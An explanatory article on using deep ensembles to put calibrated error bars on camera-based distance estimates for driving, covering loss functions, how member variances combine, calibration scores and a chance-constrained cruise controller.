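# Deep ensembles for uncertainty in driving perception: combining member disagreement with predicted variance

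## Why a driving system needs error bars on what it sees

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task, with their outputs combined into one answer. In driving, the task is usually perception, or turning sensor data into facts about the road, such as where the other vehicles are and how far away. For each quantity, the ensemble gives an estimate and a variance, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. The variance combines the noise each network, or *member*, predicts in its own estimate with the disagreement among members. It is still an open question whether this combined variance gives error bars of the right size.

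A car that follows another using only cameras has to estimate the *headway*, the distance from its front bumper to the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. If the estimate is 20 m and the car is closing at 10 m/s (36 km/h), it must brake at a steady 2.5 m/s² to shed that speed difference within 20 m. If the estimate is 1 m too long, the real gap is 19 m and the car needs 2.6 m/s², which hardly matters. If the estimate is 6 m too long, the gap is 14 m and the car needs 3.6 m/s², over 40% more. A controller that receives only the 20 m estimate cannot distinguish between these two errors.

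Distances estimated from camera images are commonly wrong by several metres. In *Monocular Per-Object Distance Estimation with Masked Object Modeling*, Panariello, Mancusi and colleagues (2024) estimated the distance to each road user from a single image. Their root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was 2.95 m on KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings, and 5.09 m on nuScenes, where distances run to 150 m. For traffic signs, *MapAnything* (2025) reports that one depth model's median position error was 2.3 m at a range of 5 to 10 m and 5 m at 25 to 30 m. Newer models also lose accuracy with range. In the tests of *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the single-camera model with the best overall score was off by an average of 15% of the true distance within 100 m, and 52% between 100 and 200 m. The best two-camera model was off by 13% and 17% over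 the same ranges.

Averages like these are not much use to a driving system, because the error changes from one image to the next. A clearly visible car at 8 m should get a smaller error bar than a grey blur in the rain at 60 m.

### From an image to an interval

The estimate typically comes from a *convolutional network*, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to known answers. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, so an edge or a wheel produces the same response wherever it appears, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. Predicting a number on a continuous scale, such as a distance, is called *regression*, while predicting a label such as "car" or "cyclist" is called classification.

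A plain regression network outputs one number per image, while each member of a deep ensemble outputs two, an estimate and a variance. The variance is the expected squared error. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in metres. Most work in this area assumes the errors follow a *Gaussian distribution*, a bell curve defined by its mean and variance. About 68% of a Gaussian lies within one standard deviation of the mean, and 90% within 1.645 standard deviations.

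From there it is a short step to a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the true value with a given probability. The 90% interval is

mean ± 1.645 × standard deviation.

For a normal distribution, an estimate of 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m has a 90% interval from 18.4 to 21.6 m. With a standard deviation of 6 m, the interval runs from 10.1 to 29.9 m. Other probabilities change only the number that multiplies the standard deviation, which is 1.645 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%.

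Now suppose the car estimates a gap of 20 m and must keep at least 15 m. If the standard deviation is 1 m, the chance that the true gap is already shorter than 15 m is below one in a million. If it is 6 m, the chance is about one in five. To be 95% sure of having 15 m, the car needs an estimate of at least 16.6 m in the first case and 24.9 m in the second, so at 20 m it can carry on in the first but should slow down in the second. The cruise controller in *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties* (Li, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) increases its required gap with the standard deviation in the same way.

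### Coverage and calibration

This arithmetic depends on the standard deviation being right, which the formula doesn't guarantee. We can check it by measuring *coverage*, which *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) defines as the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. Suppose we have 1,000 images with known headways and compute a 90% interval for each. If 900 of the intervals contain the true headway, they are *calibrated* at that level. If only 700 do, they are overconfident, and if 980 do, they are conservative. The paper warns that overconfident error bars can create "a false sense of security", which arguably leaves a model less fit for safety-critical use than one with no error bars at all.

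A system can easily be calibrated without being useful. Suppose the headways in a set of test drives are spread evenly between 1 and 25 m, and a system ignores the camera and reports a 90% interval of 2.2 to 23.8 m for every image. That interval contains the true headway 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it is too wide to be useful for driving. Useful predictions also need *sharpness*, which means that the predicted distribution is narrow. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) states the usual goal as making predictions as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated.

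Coverage is also an average, so it can hide large differences between kinds of images. If 80% of the images show a near car and 20% a far one, intervals that cover 97.5% of the near cases and 60% of the far ones have an overall coverage of exactly 90%.

### Noise in the image, gaps in the training

An error bar has to account for two different sources of error. In the images that Li and colleagues used, which were 224 pixels square, the lead car shrinks to a black pixel once it is more than about 20 m away. Headways of 22 m and 25 m then look nearly the same, and collecting more images from the same cameras would not help tell them apart. Uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in the input is called *aleatoric*.

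*Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more training data could reduce it. Suppose a network trained only on images of one kind of sedan has to estimate the distance to a fire truck. Many different settings of its weights fit the sedan images about equally well, but they can give quite different distances for the truck, even if the image is sharp.

A single network that outputs its own variance can estimate the noise in its data and still be overconfident on inputs its training data didn't cover. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019) demonstrates this on a toy problem with 1,000 noisy points along a sine curve, with inputs between −3 and 3. A network with a mean and a variance output closely matched the true curve and its noise inside that range but was overconfident outside it.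 Averaging over 1,000 settings of the weights that were plausible given the data produced more reasonable error bars where there were no points, but this is far too slow for large networks. An ensemble approximates that average with a handful of trained networks, which is why disagreement between its members is read as epistemic uncertainty.

Whether anyone can measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately is disputed, partly because their definitions are unclear. What counts as irreducible depends on what one holds fixed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can sometimes explain what a simpler one treats as noise. Similarly, a sharper camera would show the car that now appears as a black pixel. The phrase "more training data" is also ambiguous. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which all the uncertainty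 is epistemic by the field's standard measure, yet no amount of further data from the same source reduces it, while one observation from elsewhere removes it entirely. The fire truck is a roughly similar case, since another million pictures of sedans might not reduce the uncertainty at all, but a few pictures of fire trucks might reduce it a great deal.

Measurements also suggest that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) split the uncertainty of twelve kinds of image classifier, including deep ensembles, into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the parts was at least 0.78 for every method, so the two mostly rose and fell together. These results are for labels, and distances could behave differently. *Uncertainty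 separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) does offer a procedure for separating the two reliably. It gathers more data wherever the uncertainty is high, retrains the model, repeats these steps, and treats whatever uncertainty persists as aleatoric. This may well work in a laboratory, but a moving car cannot use it to separate the uncertainty in a single image.

### When the road differs from the training data

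The fire truck is also a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the scenes a system meets in use and those in its training data. Feng and colleagues give other examples: snow that degrades the sensors, poor camera images at night, and a motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe. Developers limit the problem by fixing an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to drive. They cannot remove it this way because no one can test a network in every situation it might meet on the road, as Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020).

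When driving conditions differ from those in the training data, the network's estimates get worse, and the earlier evidence that its intervals were calibrated no longer applies. That evidence came from counting how often the intervals contained the true value on familiar images. Intervals with 90% coverage on dry roads in daylight could have almost any coverage in snow. They stay calibrated only if the variance grows in step with the errors, and there is little reason to expect that from a network that has never trained on snow.

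### Scores for ranking and scores for size

To compare methods, researchers summarize many thousands of error bars in a single score. Some scores measure whether the worse estimates have larger error bars. Others measure whether the error bars are the right size in absolute terms.

AUSE, the *area under the sparsification error curve*, measures how well a model's stated uncertainty ranks its predictions by error. One curve shows the average error of the predictions that remain after discarding the most uncertain 1%, then 2%, and so on. A second curve shows the same average when the predictions with the largest true errors are discarded first, which is the best any ordering could achieve. AUSE is the area between the two curves, so a perfect score is zero.

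AUCE, the *area under the calibration error curve*, measures whether the predicted uncertainty has the right absolute size. Gustafsson and colleagues introduced it in their 2019 comparison. They build intervals at 100 confidence levels between 0 and 1, measure the coverage at each level, and take the area under the curve of absolute gaps between stated and actual coverage. This area amounts to the average gap, and zero is again perfect.

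Class labels have no interval to check, so the corresponding measure for them is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence, often into ten bins, and takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of labels that are correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a network labels 1,000 objects with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 800 of them right, the gap in that bin is 0.1.

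A method can do perfectly on ranking and fail completely on size. Here are five made-up distance estimates, each with a stated standard deviation one tenth as large as its actual error:

| Actual error (m) | Stated standard deviation (m) | 90% interval reaches (m) | Truth inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | ±0.08 | no |
| 1 | 0.1 | ±0.16 | no |
| 2 | 0.2 | ±0.33 | no |
| 4 | 0.4 | ±0.66 | no |
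| 8 | 0.8 | ±1.32 | no |

The predicted standard deviations rank the errors perfectly, so AUSE is zero, yet none of the five intervals contains the true value. Multiplying every standard deviation by ten would make all five intervals contain it and leave AUSE unchanged. Milder versions of this problem are easy to miss. If the errors are Gaussian and every stated standard deviation is half of what it should be, the 90% intervals cover only 59% of cases, and AUSE does not reveal the shortfall.

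Conversely, the system that ignored its camera could score a near-perfect AUCE by reporting a suitable fixed range at every confidence level, but its error bars would be the same on every image and so couldn't rank images by uncertainty. Which score matters more depends on the use. A correct ranking is enough for an engineer who wants to pull the worst 1% of frames for human review, but a controller that converts standard deviations into metres of extra gap needs error bars of the right size.

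Researchers disagree about how well an ensemble's variance meets this standard, and four views recur. Those who trust it most think the total variance, noise plus disagreement, can go straight to the vehicle's controller. Others hold that the predicted variance and the disagreement mean different things, so a driving system should read them separately. A third group doubts that the full ensemble is worth the computation, because a single network or a less demanding kind of ensemble does as well. The fourth view, found in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), is that the ensemble's variance is "only a heuristic measure" and that engineers must set the interval widths afterwards, using held-out images with known distances.

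## How several networks produce one mean and one variance

Each network in the ensemble outputs two numbers, a predicted value and an estimate of the variance of its own error. Nix and Weigend introduced this design in 1994 in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*. A laser scanner can supply the true headway for each training image, but no instrument can measure the variance of the network's error. Nix and Weigend therefore used a loss function that trains both outputs from the true values alone.

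### A loss that trains both outputs

A loss function scores each prediction, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average score. The usual loss for regression is the squared error, (y − μ)², where y is the true distance and μ is the estimate. It has no variance term, so it can't train a network to predict variance.

The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) does contain one. Treat the true distance as a draw from a Gaussian with the network's mean μ and variance σ². Take the probability density of that Gaussian at the true distance, then take minus its logarithm. Apart from a constant, the result is

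NLL = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

A network could shrink the error term, on the right, as far as it liked by reporting an enormous variance. The log term, on the left, prevents this because it grows with the variance. Here is how they trade off when an estimate is 2 m out:

| Stated variance (m²) | Log term | Error term | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 0.13 | 1.51 |

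The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4 m². A network has no access to its error on any one image, so it minimizes the loss over a group of images that look alike by outputting their average squared error. The predicted variance therefore estimates squared error from all causes. Nix and Weigend point out that this includes the model's own misfit as well as the noise in the data, although most later work treats the variance as noise alone.

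The variance must also stay positive, but a network's raw output can be any number. Nix and Weigend passed it through an exponential. Many later networks use the *softplus* function, log(1 + eᶻ), which turns a raw output z of −5 into 0.007, 0 into 0.69 and 5 into 5.007. Softplus grows more slowly for large values. When the raw output rises from 5 to 6, softplus adds about 1 to the variance, while an exponential multiplies it by 2.7. Programmers usually also add a small constant to the variance, such as 0.000001, so that the loss never divides by zero.

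Nix and Weigend tested their network on an artificial wave whose noise they had set. On 100,000 new points, 67.0% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for a perfect Gaussian. On recordings of a laser's intensity, the match was good for the training data, but the figures were only 63.1% and 88.0% for new data. The network was therefore somewhat overconfident even on new data from the same laser.

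### Why hard cases can go under-trained

Training moves the estimate for each image by an amount proportional to the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as the estimate changes. For the squared error (with a conventional factor of ½), the gradient is μ − y, so larger errors bring larger corrections. For the NLL it is

(μ − y) / σ².

Suppose a network is off by 0.5 m on a near car and 4 m on a far one, and it predicts variances equal to the squared errors, 0.25 and 16 m². Under squared error, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is eight times larger for the far car than for the near one. The NLL divides each error by its variance, which gives gradients of 2 for the near car and 0.25 for the far one, so the near car's gradient is now eight times the far car's.

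This is an advantage if the far car really is a black pixel that no network could place better, because training effort then goes where it can help. In Nix and Weigend's artificial example, it reduced the mean squared error on fresh data from 0.593 to 0.570 (as a share of the target's overall variance), where the true curve would have scored 0.563. But early in training, an error may be large only because the network hasn't learned that case yet. The variance then rises to match the error, the correction shrinks, and the case stays unlearned. Nix and Weigend warned of this and recommended training in three phases: first the mean alone, then the variance alone on a separate half of the data, and finally both together.

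Much of the later work skipped those phases. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the consequences by training networks on a sine curve with almost no noise. With the squared error, a network reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. With the NLL, it still missed much of the curve after 10 million updates, and its predicted variance included the error from the parts it had missed. The failure recurred with different random starting weights and training algorithms. An ensemble would probably not fix this, since all five members could fit the same hard cases poorly.

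Their remedy, *β-NLL*, multiplies each example's loss by σ²ᵝ, which training treats as a constant. The gradient on the mean becomes (μ − y) / σ²⁻²ᵝ. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as the squared error. Seitzer and colleagues advise starting with 0.5, which divides the error by the standard deviation instead of the variance. The near and far cars in the example above then produce gradients of equal size on the mean.

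β-NLL fixed the sine curve. On a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up and places objects, it cut the root mean squared error in predicting an object's movement from 0.00163 to 0.00096. In a simpler simulation of sliding objects, the examples that the ordinary NLL had neglected turned out to be the most important ones, because they captured the physical interactions. The nearest of their tests to driving was less encouraging. They estimated depth in photographs of indoor scenes, and β = 0.5 improved the root mean squared error only from 0.385 to 0.379, while the log-likelihood (higher is better) fell from −4.52 to −7.50. The distances got slightly better and the predicted distributions got worse.

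Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, reproduced the failed sine fit and found two simpler fixes. The first was a warm-up, in which they held the variance constant while the network learned the mean, then trained both. The second was to penalise large weights more heavily in the variance part of the network than in the mean part, which worked even without a warm-up. Longer training did not help. They note that deep ensembles usually have no warm-up.

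Researchers still disagree about how often the problem occurs in practice. The algebra isn't in doubt, and *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppression for regression on imbalanced data. But in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained until the mean had converged and generally did not see the problem on 13 prediction targets, including molecular properties and people's ages in photographs. For the photographs, the average error was 4.86 years with the plain NLL, 4.87 with β-NLL and 4.88 with a network that learned only the mean. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the validation NLL was best, before the mean had converged. Early stopping can't explain the sine curve, which was still badly fitted after 10 million updates, so the problem probably depends on the data.

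*Halo* (2026) reports that forecasting networks made better point estimates when they also learned a variance with β-NLL. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) sets a sensible minimum standard, which is that a network with a variance output should have a mean squared error no worse than that of the same network trained for the mean alone. This is easy to test on a distance estimator.

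Jordahn and colleagues ran into a different problem. A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so its training errors approach zero, and training with the NLL pushes the predicted variances towards zero too. The errors on new examples don't shrink in the same way. On the photographs, the plain network's test NLL fell from 27.4 to 3.37 after they multiplied all the variances by a single constant fitted on held-out data. The order of the variances was often roughly right, and only their scale was wrong. Camera networks for driving are also large, so their predicted variances could be far too small for the same reason.

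### Training the members

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned the two-output network into the standard deep ensemble. Their recipe is short:

1. Build a network that outputs a mean and a variance, and train it with the NLL.
2. Train several such networks independently, five by default, each on the full training set.
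3. Give each network different random starting weights and its own random order of training examples.
4. Average the predicted distributions with equal weights.

Older ensemble methods often trained each member on its own *bootstrap* sample, made by drawing as many examples as the dataset holds, with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bootstrapping suits simple models that would otherwise come out identical. Neural networks differ anyway, because the loss has many low points and different random starts lead to different ones. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bootstrap samples, performance got worse, presumably because each network had fewer distinct examples to learn from.

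The original deep ensembles method also includes an optional step, adversarial training, which adds a slightly altered copy of each training example, shifted by 1% of the input range in the direction that raises the loss. This did not significantly help in the original regression tests. A single network's NLL was 2.82 on the power plant data with or without it, and worsened from −5.65 to −4.08 on the naval propulsion data.

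The choice of five members is empirical. On ImageNet, one network scored an NLL of 0.959, five scored 0.809 and ten scored 0.789. Five members therefore gave almost nine tenths of the improvement from ten, with half the computation.

### Adding the two variances

Each of the five members produces a Gaussian for each image, but a controller needs one prediction. Averaging the five probability densities gives a *mixture*. Sampling a distance from the mixture means picking one member at random and drawing from that member's Gaussian.

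The mixture's mean, μ̄, is the average of the members' means. Its variance follows from a general rule: the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the average square is σ² + μ². Averaging over the members and subtracting the squared overall mean gives the formula in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues:

total variance = average(σ² + μ²) − μ̄².

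Regrouping the terms gives

total variance = average(σ²) + [average(μ²) − μ̄²].

By the same rule, the bracket is the variance of the members' means, which is the average of (μ − μ̄)². This is the members' disagreement, so the total variance is the average predicted variance plus the disagreement. This sum is exact for a mixture, whether or not each term measures what people think it does.

Suppose five members look at the same image of a lead car:

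| Member | Mean (m) | Predicted variance (m²) | Distance from overall mean (m) | Squared (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 17 | 1.5 | −3 | 9 |
| **Average** | **20** | **1.5** | **0** | **3.5** |

The predicted variance is 1.5 m² and the disagreement is 3.5 m², so the total is 5 m². The original formula gives the same total. The squared means average 403.5, adding 1.5 gives 405, and subtracting 20² leaves 5.

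The standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24 m, so the 90% interval runs from 16.3 to 23.7 m. Predicted variance alone would give 18.0 to 22.0 m, which excludes the estimates of two of the five members. The two parts have to be added as variances, because adding their standard deviations, 1.22 and 1.87 m, would give 3.09 m, which is too large.

### Disagreement alone is too small

A popular shortcut is to train several networks on squared error, without variance outputs, and use the spread of their estimates as the error bar. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this with five networks on Year Prediction MSD, a dataset for predicting a song's release year from audio features. Intervals meant to contain 80% of the true values contained about 20%. If the errors were Gaussian, the stated standard deviations would have been about one fifth as large as they should have been. Five networks that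 also predicted their own variances were well calibrated on the same data.

The shortcut fails because networks can agree on an answer that is still uncertain. If songs with similar audio come from many different years, every network learns roughly the average year, so their estimates hardly differ even when the true years vary widely. The same would happen with headways if a blurred shape were equally likely to be 22 or 25 m away and every network estimated 23.5 m.

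The same paper compares the methods on ten standard datasets, three of which appear here. Lower NLL is better, and values are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Disagreement only, 5 networks | Disagreement only, 10 networks | One network with predicted variance | Full ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
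| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |

The scores in the disagreement-only columns are high because the error term grows fast when the variance is too small. If the standard deviation is one fifth of what it should be, the average error term rises from 0.5 to 12.5, while the log term falls by only 1.6.

Most of the improvement on the energy and power plant data comes from learning a variance. Going from one such network to five adds much less, and on the power plant data the difference is within the margin of error. On the naval data the choice of method makes little difference. The ensemble helps more away from the training data, at least in a toy example with 20 training points on a cubic curve, where Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that its benefit grew with distance from those points.

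These were small networks with a single hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, trained for 40 passes through the data. Networks this small are less likely to memorise their training set, so their predicted variances may stay more accurate on new data than those of a large camera network.

### When adding the parts gives too much

Adding disagreement to predicted variance is the right calculation for a mixture, but the mixture isn't necessarily the right description of the error. The general rule for variances also gives an identity that holds for any true distance:

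average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + disagreement.

In the five-member example, the members' squared errors must therefore average at least 3.5 m², wherever the lead car is, but their predicted variances average only 1.5 m². If this happened consistently across images, the members would be overconfident, and adding their disagreement to the predicted variance would help correct that.

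Now suppose the members are already calibrated, with predicted variance and average squared error both equal to 4 m², and their disagreement is 1 m². By the identity, the expected squared error of their mean is 4 − 1 = 3 m², but the formula for the total variance gives 4 + 1 = 5 m². With Gaussian errors, the ensemble's 90% interval would then cover nearly 97% of cases.

*Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022) cites a general result that a mixture of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too wide. Averaging has a similar effect on classifiers. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) averaged 30 networks on each of three image datasets, and the averaged predictions were consistently less confident than those of the individual networks. A deep ensemble is therefore better calibrated than its members only if the members are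 overconfident.

Schulz and Lerch compared the mixture with averaging *quantiles*, the values below which a given share of the distribution lies. This method averages the members' 5% points, their 95% points, and so on. For Gaussian members, this means averaging their means and standard deviations. If two members predict means of 7 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, the method gives a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while the mixture has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.8. In their study of wind gust forecasts, a family of quantile-averaging methods, some with a width fitted on held-out data, did better than the mixture.

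The basic version of this method ignores disagreement between members, though. For the five headway estimates, it gives an interval of 18.0 to 22.0 m, almost the same as the interval from predicted variance alone. Ignoring disagreement may be fine for wind gusts, where the members are well trained on similar weather, but it would remove the only sign of uncertainty when members predict small variances and widely different means.

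The best way to combine members is still an open question, as Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*. They studied a family of averages that includes the mixture and *geometric pooling*, which averages the logarithms of the densities. They proved that only the range from geometric pooling to the mixture guarantees a better log-likelihood than the members achieve individually. This result supports the mixture, but also the other averages in that range. Their experiments were on classifying images and text. For the five headway estimates, geometric pooling would give 17.9 to 21.8 m, because it too leaves disagreement out of the variance.

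### One Gaussian in place of five

Even those who accept the mixture rarely use it directly. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which makes intervals and probabilities easy to compute. In the five-member example, this introduces almost no error, since the Gaussian's 90% interval, from 16.3 to 23.7 m, also contains 90% of the mixture.

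A single Gaussian works less well when the members' predictions form two separate groups. For example, two members might predict the distance to the rear edge of a truck's long, empty flatbed, at 15 m, while two others predict the distance to its cab, at 25 m, each with a variance of 1 m². The mean is 20 m, the disagreement is 25 m² and the total variance is 26 m². The single Gaussian is centred on 20 m, a distance to which all four members assign very low probability, and its 90% interval runs from 11.6 to 28.4 m. Two ranges, from 13.4 to 16.6 m and from 23.4 to 26.6 m, would hold 90% of the mixture with well under half the total width.

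The wide interval does include the flatbed, so it might seem to err on the safe side. But a controller may need the chance that the gap is shorter than some limit, and the Gaussian can get this wrong in either direction:

| Chance that the gap is below | Mixture | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0.07% | 6% |
| 17 m | 49% | 28% |

The car would be needlessly cautious at a limit of 12 m, and at 17 m it would underestimate the danger by almost half, even though the variance it uses exactly matches the mixture's. It could avoid both errors by keeping all the means and variances and computing the probability directly from the mixture, which would require a few more lines of arithmetic.

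### The noise in a five-member variance

Disagreement is a variance estimated from very few numbers. If the members' estimates scatter like independent draws from a Gaussian, standard statistics gives the precision. The sum of their squared deviations from their own mean, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, where M is the number of members. That distribution has a mean of M − 1 and a variance of 2(M − 1), so the relative standard error of the estimated disagreement is

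√(2(M − 1)) / (M − 1) = √(2 / (M − 1)).

If the members' predicted means are normally distributed, the relative standard error of the estimated variance between them is 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 networks.

The mixture formula also introduces a small bias because it divides by M. With five members, the calculated disagreement is on average 20% lower than it would be for a very large ensemble. Dividing by M − 1 removes the bias and would raise the disagreement in the example from 3.5 to about 4.4 m².

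If a very large ensemble had a disagreement of 3.5 m² and a predicted variance of 1.5 m² on some image, its 90% interval would be the estimate ± 3.7 m. An ensemble of only five members would, nine times out of ten, have a disagreement between 0.5 and 6.6 m². With the same predicted variance, the half-width of its interval could then be between 2.3 and 4.7 m, depending only on the networks' random starting weights.

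This noise probably explains part of why disagreement alone scored poorly in the NLL comparison. Five networks sometimes agree closely by chance, and the error term then becomes huge. Ten networks do so less often, which fits the drop in NLL from 35.78 to 22.04 on the power plant data. In a full ensemble, the total variance can't fall below the predicted variance, so chance agreement raises the NLL less. The noise hardly matters on images where predicted variance makes up most of the total, but it matters most where the members' predictions are far apart. On those images, five networks can show that something is wrong but give only a rough idea of how wide the interval should be.

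## The view that the total variance can go straight to the vehicle's controller

The engineer's case for the total variance is that the reason a distance estimate might be wrong doesn't affect how a controller should brake for the car ahead. If the true gap could be 3 m shorter than the estimate, the car needs the same extra room whether rain has blurred the image or the training data contained no vehicles like the one ahead. The total variance covers both causes, and control engineers already have a standard way to convert a variance into metres of extra gap.

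The computation is fast enough for driving. In *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, three networks needed about 14 milliseconds per reading on a desktop graphics card, and planning the car's response took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Few driving systems work this way yet. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* that uncertainty estimates mainly serve as a diagnostic and rarely reach planning or control. They used a classifier's uncertainty about the next bend to slow a racing car, but the classifier was not an ensemble. The most complete example with a deep ensemble is the adaptive cruise controller of Li and colleagues, which holds the driver's set speed and slows down to follow a slower car.

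### Six networks and two cameras

The car has a camera on each side of its windshield. Each member of the ensemble turns each image into a list of 1,280 numbers, using the same weights for both images. A smaller network then combines the two lists and outputs a headway and a predicted variance.

Li and colleagues departed from the standard method by using six different designs, from AlexNet (2012) to the newer EfficientNet, and training each on its own random 80% of the images. This probably makes the members more varied, but it also changes what their disagreement measures. If one design is worse at estimating distance, its poor estimates raise the variance on every image, including those where the other five are correct.

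All 20,706 training examples came from a single map in Carla, a driving simulator. They show one model of lead car, a Lincoln sedan, at noon in clear weather, with headways from 1 to 25 m. The researchers left out longer headways because the cameras' resolution was too low. A maximum of 25 m is short for a motorway, since a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers that distance in 1.25 seconds.

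A controller of this kind must therefore also keep the lead car in view. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) makes this an explicit condition for robots that follow a leader by camera. The control loop is meaningful only while the leader stays within the distances and angles at which the perception system works reliably.

### From a probability to a margin

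Every half second, the controller plans the vehicle's acceleration for the next three seconds in one-second steps, then follows the plan only until it makes a new one. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. The controller chooses the plan with the lowest penalty for hard or jerky acceleration, departures from the set speed and any speed difference from the lead car.

The plan should also keep the headway above a safe distance, which Li and colleagues set at 15 m. Nobody can guarantee this if the error is Gaussian, because a Gaussian has no largest value. They used a *chance constraint* instead, which requires the gap to be long enough with a chosen probability:

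probability(gap ≥ 15 m) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ε is the allowed violation rate. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Correlated Uncertainty* (2019) contrasts this with worst-case design, in which every constraint must hold with certainty. For a Gaussian error, the chance constraint is equivalent to

mean gap ≥ 15 m + z × standard deviation,

where z is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability ε. For a violation rate of 5%, z is 1.645. The car's own acceleration changes the mean gap but not the standard deviation, so the margin is a fixed number by the time planning starts. The planner can handle it as easily as a plain minimum distance.

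The rates that Li and colleagues chose are much looser than 5%:

| Time ahead | Allowed violation rate | Margin (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.2 | +0.84 |
| 2 s | 0.4 | +0.25 |
| 3 s | 0.6 | −0.25 |

The third margin is negative, so more uncertainty makes the controller less cautious about the gap three seconds ahead. The controller allows the mean planned gap at that step to fall below 15 m, and allows a larger shortfall when the standard deviation is larger.

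Li and colleagues relaxed the later steps because the variance grows with time. The car also never drives the third second as first planned, because it replans several times before then. And 15 m is already a generous buffer, since a mean gap of that size is five standard deviations from contact if the standard deviation is 3 m. But in that case the fixed 15 m provides most of the protection, and the ensemble's variance only adjusts it.

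Even the 80% probability in the first step is closer to a preference than a guarantee. In an emergency there may be no plan that meets the constraint, so the planner is allowed to leave less than the required gap, with a penalty of 50 units per metre of shortfall. Driving 5 m/s below the set speed adds a penalty of 125 units per step, so accepting a smaller gap can reduce the total penalty in ordinary driving too.

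Suppose the lead car drives at a steady 15 m/s, the following car's set speed is 20 m/s, each distance estimate has a standard deviation of 2 m, and the gap only just meets the first constraint. If the following car speeds up by 1 m/s during the first second, its speed penalty over the three steps falls by 135 units. The half metre of lost margin adds 25 units, and the acceleration and the speed difference add 14, so the total penalty falls by 96. The controller therefore prefers a plan with a shortfall, but Li and colleagues prove their probability only for plans without one.

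### Three tests in simulation

The first test covered perception alone. In a separate 20-second run with the same lead car and weather, the true headway stayed within one standard deviation of the ensemble's estimate. Beyond 20 m, the members' estimates diverged and the total variance grew, as it should. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the ensemble estimates distance accurately and quantifies its uncertainty.

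A calibrated Gaussian band of one standard deviation should contain the truth only about 68% of the time, though. The probability that it contains the truth in every one of just 20 independent frames is about 1 in 2,000. In this run, either the band was too wide or the errors in successive frames were not independent.

Consecutive images of the same car look almost identical, so their errors were probably not independent. In the extreme case, one error persists through the whole run, and the run counts as a single observation. A calibrated band would contain that observation 68% of the time, and a band half as wide as it should be would still contain it 38% of the time. Measuring 68% coverage to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 330 independent cases.

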